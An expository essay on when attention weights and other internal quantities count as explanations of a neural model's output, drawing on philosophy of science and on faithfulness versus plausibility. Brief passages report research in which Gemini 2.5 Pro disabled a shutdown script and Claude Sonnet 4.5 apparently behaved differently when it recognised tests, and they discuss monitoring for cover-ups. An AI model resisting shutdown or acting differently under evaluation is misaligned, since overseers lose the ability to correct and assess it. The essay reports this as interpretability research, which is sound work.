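# When an internal quantity counts as the explanation of an AI model's behavior

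## Attention weights and the claim that they explain an output

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers. Anyone with access to the model can read all of them, but reading them does not settle which, if any, are the reason for the output. Researchers and software developers still often pick out one kind of internal number, show it to users and call it the explanation. When such a number counts as an explanation is a question for both machine learning and the philosophy of science, which has older accounts of explanation.

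People have argued over attention weights more than any other internal quantity. An attention weight is a non-negative number that sets how much of one part of the input goes into a summary the model uses to make its prediction. Developers have presented attention weights as explanations since the mid-2010s, usually by shading the words of a text, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the shading explains anything.

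### How a text classifier uses attention

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative cannot do arithmetic on words, so it first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training sets the numbers in this table, along with the model's other adjustable numbers, by changing them little by little until the predictions fit the labels on thousands of example reviews. A word has the same table entry wherever it occurs, so "dreadful" starts out with the same vector in "a dreadful film" and in "not dreadful at all".

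The encoder, the next part of the model, revises each vector using the words around it. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), whose experiments began the dispute, mainly used a recurrent network as the encoder. A recurrent network processes the words in order and computes a new vector at each one from that word and the previous vector. The paper's network was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which makes one pass from left to right and another from right to left and combines the results. The vector at position t, written hₜ, therefore carries information about the whole review, with most of it usually coming from the words near t.

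The model now has one vector per word and needs a single vector for the review. It could take a plain average. An attention layer takes a weighted average instead, with weights that it computes afresh for each review. It begins by giving each position a similarity score sₜ, which measures how well hₜ matches a query vector Q. In question answering, for instance, Q represents the question. Jain and Wallace used two common scoring rules: the scaled dot product, sₜ = hₜ · Q / √m, where m is the length of the vectors, and an additive rule that passes hₜ and Q through a small network. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

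αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Every weight is positive and together they sum to 1. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

The vector that a weight multiplies is its value vector; in this simple model that is just hₜ. A final layer compares c with a learned vector θ and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ, so that the prediction is ŷ = σ(θ · c). Since c is a sum, the number inside σ splits into one term per position:

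θ · c = Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

The quantity θ · hₜ is a kind of word score, equal to what the total would be if position t had all the weight. The three-word review "plot was dreadful", with invented numbers, shows how the weight and the score combine.

| Word | Similarity score | Attention weight | Word score | Weight × word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| was | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
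| dreadful | 1.10 | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 |

The last column adds up to −0.54, which σ turns into a probability of about 0.37 that the review is positive. That is below one half, so the model classifies the review as negative. "Plot" has the most weight, but its term in the sum is slightly positive. The only negative term comes from "dreadful", which has half the weight of "plot". A softmax weight cannot be negative, so it does not show which way a word pushes the prediction, nor does it show how strongly, since that also depends on the word score.

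Trained models produce similar mismatches. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, ran several explanation methods on one sentence and one sentiment model. The word with the highest attention weight was "popular". None of the other methods ranked it first, though all the methods, including attention, rated "questionable" as highly significant. The disagreement does not prove the other methods right, but a user who saw only the attention weights would reach a different conclusion about which word mattered most.

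### Many layers and many heads

The classifier above has one attention layer and so one set of weights per review. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has far more. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and let attention do all the mixing between positions. In a transformer each position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The model scores each query against every key, applies the softmax, and uses the resulting weights to add up the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with dₖ for the length of a key, the whole operation is

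Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned projections. The original transformer had eight heads for each round of attention, with one round in each of the six layers that process the incoming sentence and two in each of the six that produce the outgoing one, for a total of 144 heads. Each head produces a separate distribution of weights for every position, so the first six layers alone produce 960 distributions for a twenty-word sentence. Later models have many more heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) lists 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads, for a small Llama model with three billion parameters, and Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, counts thousands in a model with 70 billion.

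In such a model, a word has many attention weights, and somebody has to decide how to reduce them to one number. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes some of the usual methods. The simplest uses only the last layer's weights from a special classification position to each word, so it ignores how earlier layers moved information between positions. A second method, attention rollout, multiplies the weight matrices of successive layers together. A third scales each last-layer weight by how sensitive the output is to it. These methods can rank the same words differently, and nothing in the forward computation singles out one result as *the* importance of a word. Attention weights also describe only part of the computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its input back onto its output, so some information bypasses the attention weights, and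 a further small network then transforms each position's vector separately.

The 2019 experiments therefore tested attention in models with a single attention layer directly below the output, where it was at least clear which weights the claim was about. Determining whether their results carry over to large transformers requires separate evidence.

### From alignment charts to explanations

Attention was introduced to fix a problem in machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead gave each word of the translation its own weighted sum over the source positions. They also printed the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along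 the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the bright cells correctly followed the reversed word order of the French. The researchers took the grid to show which source positions counted as more important for each translated word. A reader who knows both languages can check such a grid, which may be part of why it persuaded people.

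Researchers soon used the display for tasks that offer no such check. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) laid an image-captioning model's weights over the photograph and described the result as a way to visualize what the model "sees". They also used these maps to get a sense of why some captions were wrong. The equivalent for text is a heat map that shades each input word according to its weight. Jain and Wallace print one for a scathing film review that the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. A reader who sees "waste" shaded in "what a waste of time" will naturally conclude that this word was largely responsible for the negative verdict.

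Medical researchers took up the idea early because doctors want grounds for a prediction. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model to predict heart failure from the health records of some 263,000 patients, and they were more careful than most who came later. They saw that a recurrent encoder makes the weights hard to read because each vector already contains traces of earlier visits, so they used recurrent networks to compute the weights but not the visit vectors. They also distinguished the weight from the contribution. In their account, the weight on a visit shows that the visit was influential but not why, and finding the contribution of a particular diagnosis requires multiplying the weight by the content it acts on. The fifth column of the "plot was dreadful" table gives this contribution, while a heat map shows the third column.

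*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) presented a model that assigned billing and diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes, with a separate attention distribution for each of almost 9,000 codes. For each code, the model could extract the snippet of text with the most attention weight, and the paper called these snippets explanations. A physician rated how informative the snippets were without knowing which system had produced each one. These ratings are evidence of how convincing a snippet is to an expert, not of how accurately it reflects the model's computation.

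By then many in the field assumed that attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace illustrate this view with part of a sentence from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which describes attention as an important way to explain how neural models work. They leave out the qualification that follows, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation or summarization. This matters because a film-review classifier has no word-by-word correspondence for the weights to capture, and most of the later dispute was about classifiers. Jain and Wallace include themselves in the criticism, noting that one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability.

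The practice continued after their paper. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which statutes apply to the facts of a legal case. Each statute has three attention heads over the sentences of the case, and the system shows the user the top-weighted sentence from each head as its explanation. The paper describes these sentences as "most responsible" for the prediction. For the Indian statute on theft from a dwelling, one such explanation is the sentence in which the complainant finds his storeroom open and his machinery gone. The paper cites the dispute but reports that attention was still useful, and supports this by testing how removing those sentences affects the predictions.

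Other papers are less guarded. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) offers maintenance engineers attention heat maps as a "principled" explanation of each prediction its model makes about how long an engine will run before it fails. The maps for all five engines shown have the same pattern, with most of the weight on the latest readings. That may well be how the model works in general, but it is hard to see how a shared pattern could explain why one engine got a shorter forecast than another. In pathology, *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models* (2026) presents heat maps of tumor slides under a heading that calls them the classification basis, though the text below it presents them only as supplementary evidence.

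### The inference in dispute

Nobody denies that attention weights take part in the computation. They appear in the formula, and a model with different weights would in general compute a different sum. The dispute is over a further step, which a heat map invites and seldom spells out:

- Premise: this word has a high attention weight.
- Conclusion: the model gave this output because of this word.

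According to Jain and Wallace, the hidden assumption is that inputs with high weights "are responsible for model outputs". This inference has two steps, and either can fail. The first goes from a position's weight to its vector's effect on the output. The table above is a counterexample, because "plot" has the highest weight and a negligible effect on the result. The second step attributes the vector's effect to the word printed at that position. If the encoder, a recurrent network, had carried much of the content of "dreadful" into the vector at "plot", that position would have a strongly negative score of its own, and a heat map would shade a neutral word for an effect that came from its neighbor.

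Each step may hold in some models, so a critic of the inference needs evidence about how trained models behave. Jain and Wallace supplied some, chiefly by finding very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. Seven years later, Singh still warns that being able to observe attention weights is not the same as having a faithful causal explanation.

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. In the example, the explanandum is the model's negative verdict on "plot was dreadful", and the heat map presents the weight of 0.6 on "plot" as the explanans. The two sides could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether that weight explains the verdict, because they can require different things of an explanans. Mullenbach and colleagues required only that a physician find the snippet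 informative. Choi and colleagues wanted the weight together with the content it multiplies. Jain and Wallace required that a different set of weights yield a different output. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which appeared a few months after their paper, deliberately applies a lower standard than a complete explanation of the decision would have to meet. It sets the encoder aside and examines only what the attention layer does with the vectors it receives.

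Some defenders also lower the requirement by asking only that the weights be one explanation among several. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper that reads attention scores as importance, calls this the consensus. Jain and Wallace allow that one output might have several plausible explanations, but they would then want the model to highlight all of them, which a single heat map does not do.

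## The question an explanation answers

People who disagree about what an explanation must do may also disagree about what needs explaining. Someone who asks why the model classified "plot was dreadful" as negative may want to know which word led to that classification. Someone else may want to know how the model learned to treat "dreadful" as a bad sign. Knowing an internal quantity can answer the first question without helping to answer the second, so nobody can judge whether the quantity is an explanation until the question is clear.

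### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this point in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, a why-question has a topic (the fact in question), a contrast class (the alternatives to it) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. In his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", the alternative is Eve eating it if the stress is on "Adam", and Adam eating some other fruit if the stress is on "apple", so a good answer to one version of the question doesn't answer the other.

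Even with the contrast fixed, people can want different kinds of reason. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification, not the chain of activations that produced the words. A justification of the negative verdict would be that "dreadful" is a harsh word for a plot. This would be true even if the model had reached its verdict by counting letters, so it helps a reader who doubts the verdict but does little for one who doubts how the model reached it.

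Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) proposes that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. In one of its examples, Jones has paresis, a late complication that only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. Jones's syphilis explains why he has paresis when Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why he has paresis when Doe, who also had syphilis, does not.

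Suppose the film-review classifier gives "plot was superb" the same three weights as "plot was dreadful" (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3), and "superb" has a word score of 2.0. The terms now add up to 0.66 instead of −0.54, so the verdict is positive. By Lipton's test, the word scores explain why one review came out negative and the other positive. The weights cannot explain this because they are the same in both cases.

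A different contrast reverses the result. A plain average of the word scores in "plot was dreadful" would have given a 0.35 probability of a positive review, and the attention layer gave 0.37. The word scores are the same in both cases, so the weights account for the whole difference. The weights can even determine whether a review is classified as positive or negative. If a review calls the plot dreadful and the acting superb, with word scores of −2.0 and 2.0 and no other words that matter, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give a total of −0.6. Swapping the two weights gives 0.6. For that review, "because the model put more weight on 'dreadful'" is a good answer to "why negative rather than positive?".

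Lipton argued that the contrast selects among the causes. A full account of why the model classified a review as negative would include the whole computation and perhaps the whole of its training, but explaining why it chose negative rather than positive requires only what favored one verdict over the other. Lipton was replying to philosophers who doubted that the contrast adds anything. On their view, "why negative rather than positive?" might just mean "why negative?", because a review classified as negative is thereby not positive. Lipton's reply seems right for neural networks, where the full list of causes runs to millions of numbers, most of which would have been the same whatever the verdict.

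Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a case where attention is part of the answer to a contrastive question. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They wanted to explain why the model now chose the wrong option rather than the right one. They found that internal signals associated with harm and with refusal combined to lower the attention scores on the correct option, so the heads that would normally read from it did not. Intervening on this mechanism restored most of the accuracy. They present the result as preliminary. If it holds up, low attention to the correct option is part of the explanation, but only one link between the added sentence and the wrong choice.

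### One output, a regular behavior, or its origin

All of those questions were about single outputs. A developer is more likely to ask about a regularity, such as why the model tends to misread sarcastic reviews, and no single heat map can explain that. Conversely, a pattern common to every input cannot explain how one output differs from another, as with the engine forecasts.

Claims about regularities also need more evidence. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) orders the targets of explanation from a single fitted model, through the observed sample and the wider population, to the causal mechanism, and holds that each requires stronger justification than the last. Even if the word "dreadful" drove one model's verdict on one review, that does not show that other accurate models rely on the word, let alone that it tells us what makes people dislike films.

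Questions about origin concern how training produced the behavior. The model's high attention weight on "waste" then becomes something to explain, and the explanation lies in the training data and how training adjusted the parameters. Much of the work on grokking addresses questions of this type. Grokking occurs when a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to do well on new ones. A description of the finished network, however detailed, would leave out this delay.

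Attention weights are well suited to showing where a layer read from, which is a different question from why the model did something. In "plot was dreadful", the layer took 0.6 of its weighted average from the position of "plot". Even this answer needs some care, since a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. The mistake is to treat the answer as an explanation of why the verdict was negative.

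A newer tool can be used to answer another descriptive question, namely what a vector contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They call the descriptions explanations. An accurate description explains what the vector contains, but it doesn't show whether the model used that content to produce its output.

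### What the main theories require

Philosophers have proposed several general accounts of explanation, and Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) applied them to the attention debate in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They complained that researchers assume they will know an explanation when they see one. The main theories have quite different requirements for an explanation.

| Theory | What an explanation must supply | What would meet it for the film review |
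|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Premises, including a law, from which the event follows | The model's formula and its numbers, which together entail the verdict |
| Unification | A pattern of argument that covers many different cases | One account that fits thousands of verdicts |
| Causal | The process that led to the event, or the factors it depends on | Signals whose change would have changed the verdict |
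| Pragmatic | A true and relevant answer to a why-question with a given contrast | Whatever favored negative over positive |
| Psychological | A sense of understanding in the audience | A display that makes the verdict intelligible to its reader |

The deductive-nomological theory, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, is the oldest of these, and a neural network satisfies it almost too easily. The formula for the attention layer is not a law of nature, but it serves as one here, because anyone can use it and the numbers to deduce that the total is −0.54. By this standard, a printout of every parameter in a large language model would explain everything the model outputs. Few people would accept that, which suggests that they want more from an explanation than a deduction.

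On the unification view, more economical explanations are better. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes explainers on this view as abstracting from a particular event to features it shares with many others. A heat map for one review does poorly by this standard. A finding that the model relies on evaluative adjectives across all reviews would do better, even if it left out most of the computation.

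Causal theories of explanation come in two main forms. Wesley Salmon explains an effect by tracing the process that transmits influence from its cause, and James Woodward explains it by showing what would have happened to it under an intervention on the cause. Attention weights satisfy a loose version of Salmon's requirement, because they are part of the process that leads from the input words to the model's verdict. But so is every other number in the network, so being part of the process doesn't identify any one number as the reason for the verdict.

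According to Grimsley and colleagues, researchers word their explanations as causal claims but judge them by pragmatic or psychological standards. Mullenbach and colleagues, for example, judged theirs by a physician's ratings of snippets. A sense of understanding has some value to users, but a false explanation can also produce it.

### Explanations that are not causal

Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention weights cannot give causal explanations of a model's behavior, because researchers cannot change those weights while holding the rest of the system suitably fixed. They advise the field to look for non-causal explanations instead, and give the bridges of Königsberg as a standard example.

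Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed why in the 1730s. A walker has to leave each piece of land as often as she arrives, except at the start and the end of the walk, so at most two pieces can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did, so no such walk was possible. This explanation doesn't depend on the walkers' stamina or the routes they tried.

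Some facts about attention can be explained without referring to the training data or the parameters. For example, the softmax weights in a heat map are never negative because exponentials are always positive.

Another kind of explanation, the minimal model, shows that most details do not matter. Chemically different fluids behave alike near their critical points, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable. Physicists explain this by showing mathematically that the differences between the fluids' molecules do not affect this behavior at large scales. Grimsley and colleagues think this approach is especially promising for language technology because the mathematics need not map neatly onto parts of the system. It could be used to explain, for example, why networks with different internal values often behave alike.

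But these explanations do not show that the heat map can answer "Why was this review negative rather than positive?" That question is about the details of the case. A mathematical constraint explains why something had to happen whatever the details, and a minimal model explains why the details make no difference. If Grimsley and colleagues are right that the weights cannot support a causal answer, the user needs a causal answer based on something else or needs to ask a different question.

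### Predicting without explaining

An old counterexample to the deductive-nomological theory shows why a reliable prediction may not be an explanation. A storm usually follows a sharp drop in a barometer's reading, so a forecaster can predict the storm from the reading. But the reading does not explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure leads to both, and forcing the needle down by hand would not cause rain.

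The flagpole example, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, illustrates a related point about the direction of explanation. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-meter flagpole casts a ten-meter shadow. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, or the height from the shadow's length and the angle, but only the first deduction seems to explain anything. The same is true in the attention layer. Subtracting the terms for "plot" and "was" from the total of −0.54 shows that "dreadful" contributed −0.60, but the total is not the reason for that contribution.

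Van Fraassen argued that a shadow can sometimes help explain the height of the object that casts it. In his story, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will fall on a particular terrace. Critics answer that the builder's plan, not the shadow, explains the height. Either way, the example depends on a different question, why someone chose that height, so it doesn't show that shadows explain heights in ordinary cases.

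*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) draws on the philosopher Carl Craver's similar distinction between models that only reproduce a phenomenon and models that identify what produces it. Grokking offers a possible example of an internal quantity that accompanies a behavior without producing it. In some networks, the internal vectors for each class bunch tightly together late in training, an effect known as neural collapse. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) recounts that networks still generalize when researchers suppress this collapse, so it is not necessary for grokking, even if the two regularly occur together.

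An internal quantity can help predict a model's mistakes even if it doesn't cause them. Suppose the review classifier tends to make mistakes when its attention weights are spread almost evenly. An operator could send those reviews to a person for checking without knowing why the pattern holds. Perhaps long, rambling reviews flatten the weights and also make the encoder produce vectors that represent the reviews poorly, and those vectors cause the mistakes. The check would work until someone retrained the encoder and the two effects no longer occurred together. An operator who knew the cause could foresee that, and would also know that sharpening the weights wouldn't fix the mistakes.

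Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, separately tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text and whether they could be used to change a model's behavior. For detection, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For changing behavior, they worked about as well as trained methods. Good results on detection would not have guaranteed good results on changing behavior.

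### What two AI laboratories want from internal signals

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Its statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal, and using the simplest method that works. In one example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on a set of tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted an internal signal for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%, which showed that the signal affected the result.

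In another example, the team explained a model's behavior without using an internal signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and rewrote the prompt to make the priority clear. After that, the model always complied. The question was why the model resisted shutdown rather than allowing it, and the ambiguous prompt was a better answer than a list of activations would have been.

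In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that understanding a machine and improving a metric are different goals, and that researchers should commit to one of them. The objection has some force because any signal that correlates with the right outcome, like the barometer's reading, can do well on a detection task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and so passes its benchmark while missing strategic deception. They also allow proxy tasks that test understanding, in which researchers derive a prediction from their hypothesis and check whether it comes true. How much such a test is worth depends on the prediction. The barometer passes if the prediction is that a storm will follow, but fails if the prediction is that forcing the needle down will bring a storm. The rewritten prompt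 tested a prediction of this second, more demanding kind.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change of direction a year later. The team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) now puts monitoring and the investigation of unwanted behavior near the top. The need for monitoring has grown because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. A signal that reliably accompanies unwanted behavior may be enough for monitoring, even if it doesn't cause the behavior. But when the team investigates an incident, such as a model's attempt to cover up something it was not allowed to do, it wants to know the root cause, including which features of the context drove the model's decision. A signal that merely accompanies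 cover-ups would help detect the incident but would not identify its cause.

### A taxonomy of explanations for language models

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), classifies explanations along four axes: level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. The classification draws on the philosophy of science, particularly the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. The paper uses it to map current work on grokking and on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

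Grokking shows how such a map is useful. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* reviews several accounts of it and notes that nobody has yet unified them. One describes a competition between a dense part of the network that fits the training data and a sparse part that generalizes. Another describes a change in training dynamics, from a regime in which the network's internal features hardly change to one in which it learns new ones. A third treats the sudden change in the distribution of hidden weights as a phase transition, as in physics. These accounts differ in level and in mode of analysis, so they could all be true of the same network.

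The taxonomy helps clarify the attention case on three of its axes. A heat map describes one layer, while the verdict belongs to the whole model. It covers a single pass through the network and gives no information about training. It also covers only one input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds similar narrowness across the field, where explanations typically apply to only a few capabilities, prompts or neurons. The mode of analysis is harder to classify, because the weights describe where a layer read from, but users take them as an analysis of causes.

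The four axes omit the contrast, which is a real gap for attention. "Why negative rather than positive?" and "why 0.37 rather than 0.35?" concern the same layer, moment and review, so they would sit at the same point on the map. Yet for "plot was dreadful", the weights answer only the second question.

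## Faithfulness to the model and plausibility to people

People can judge an explanation of why a model called a review negative rather than positive by whether it is true of the model or by whether it makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defined these two standards, and many later papers on natural language processing (NLP) use its definitions. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Neither term was new, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers confused the two properties or did not say which one they were measuring.

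In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that the model never used, whereas an implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

### Each property without the other

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A developer can train a second network to explain a model's behavior by training it on explanations that people wrote. Its output will resemble what a person would say about the case, but nothing in its training ties that output to what the model computed.

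Developers can also train attention weights to match what people expect. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, describes a model trained with the penalty ‖A − H‖², the squared distance between its attention weights A and an expected map H drawn from human knowledge of the task. A sensible-looking map from such a model mainly shows that the training worked. The penalty may also change what the model relies on, because the weights take part in the computation, but that needs a separate check.

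Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme system, which highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the outputs that come with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions. But the highlighted words and punctuation marks had no special role in the computation. Like the barometer, the highlights help people predict something (here, whether the model is right) but do not explain anything.

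Nobody could build a system whose explanations look good only when the model is right without already knowing which outputs were wrong. But the argument only requires explanations to look slightly better when the model is right. Users will then do better with them, whether or not they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore don't accept users' performance as evidence of faithfulness.

An experiment in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how a faithful explanation could be implausible. The researchers trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about passages, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and answer options, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. In most of those cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful explanation of many of these answers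 would therefore give the question little importance. Readers would find that absurd, since a person could not answer without knowing the question, but the explanation would be describing a real flaw in the model.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

A direct test of faithfulness would compare an explanation with the model's true reasoning process. Researchers can read every number in the network, but they disagree about which description of those numbers counts as its reasoning, so they use indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests but did not endorse those assumptions.

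**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, one pair of models that make the same predictions but get different explanations is enough to show that an explanation method is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, looked for such pairs by training rival models. The assumption also justifies a test for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a short list of rules. Researchers count how often the rules' predictions match the network's.

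As a general claim about computation, the assumption is false. Merge sort and bubble sort put any list of numbers in the same order by different steps. It is harder to establish whether trained networks differ in this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that they do, using networks that had learned to add two numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. The networks represented each number as a point on a circle. One network, which had learned its attention weights, added the two points' angles. Another, whose attention weights were fixed, took the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the circle's center, so the line determines the sum.

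The midpoint method has a weakness that makes it possible to detect. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center, where all the lines cross, so the network's confidence in its answer should be lowest for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the second network. After they isolated a single circle, a formula for the midpoint method accounted for over 99% of the variance in that network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the formula for adding angles.

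Others dispute the conclusion. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract algorithm in both, despite their "low level differences". The two sides may be describing the same networks at different levels of detail. If so, the model assumption has no definite meaning until someone specifies the level. A heat map describes a low level, namely which positions a layer read from. Two models that always make the same predictions could differ at that level, so their heat maps could differ and both be accurate.

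**The prediction assumption** is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who accept it can reject an explanation method if a small change to the input greatly changes the explanation but not the output. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace's search for different attention weights behind the same output also relies on this assumption. It is easier to refute a method with such tests than to support it, since support would require checking a very large number of inputs.

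Ju and colleagues object that networks are much less stable than people. Changes too subtle for a person to notice can reverse a network's prediction, so they could plausibly sometimes change its reasoning without changing the prediction. With two possible predictions, even random reasoning would give the same one half the time. In the film-review classifier, a total of −0.54 could come from one harsh word or from several mild ones, and a faithful method should explain those two cases differently.

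**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps seem to depend on a similar assumption, since they give each word one shade regardless of the other words. The assumption justifies erasure tests, in which removing the most important words should change the output and removing the least important should not.

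The phrase "used to be my favorite", which Ju and colleagues take from an online review, is a problem for this assumption. "Favorite" is praise on its own, but after "used to be" it is part of a complaint, so no single shade describes its effect. Modular addition is a more extreme case. Knowing only one of the two numbers rules out none of the 59 possible answers, so neither number has a contribution of its own.

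The attention layer is no exception. Its total is a sum with one term per position, but the terms depend on one another. If someone deletes "dreadful" from "plot was dreadful", the softmax redistributes that word's weight, and the weight on "plot" rises from 0.6 to 0.86. The total then rises by 0.63, not by the 0.60 that the term for "dreadful" would suggest. This assumes that the encoder's other vectors stay the same, but in a real network they would usually change too.

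### Whether people can judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to recognize a faithful explanation would not need one. They also rule out comparing explanations with the reasons people would give for the correct answer. An explanation must also account for the model's mistakes, and a good reason for the right answer is unlikely to be what led the model to a wrong one.

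The alternative is to compare the explanation with the model's behavior. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction and describes several tests of this kind for written explanations. In one, researchers remove a type of input, such as the images, and check whether the model depended on it as much as its explanation implied.

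The argument against human judgment is incomplete, because checking an explanation can be easier than finding one. Someone who couldn't work out why a model failed may still be able to test a proposed reason, just as a reader can follow a proof she couldn't have written. Researchers can also create cases where they know the answer in advance, for example by adding a watermark only to training examples with one label. Jacovi and Goldberg could accept both points, since in each case people would be checking facts about the model, not whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

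Forward simulation, a test they discuss under the model assumption, is harder to reconcile with their rule. In this test, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Their success depends partly on what they already know. Almost anyone would predict a negative verdict on "what a waste of time" without an explanation, so the test needs a comparison group that sees only the input.

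Two years later, the same two researchers and three colleagues gave people a much larger role. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022), they call an explanation effective if it gives a person a coherent understanding of the model, meaning one that further examples of the model's behavior do not contradict. The definition does not explicitly require correctness. They point out that people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of correctness, and that a person who runs into a contradiction can revise her understanding. On this view, the system that highlights random words would probably fail, because a user who believed the highlights would eventually change one of those words and find that it made no difference. But this requires her to look for such cases, which a busy user may not do.

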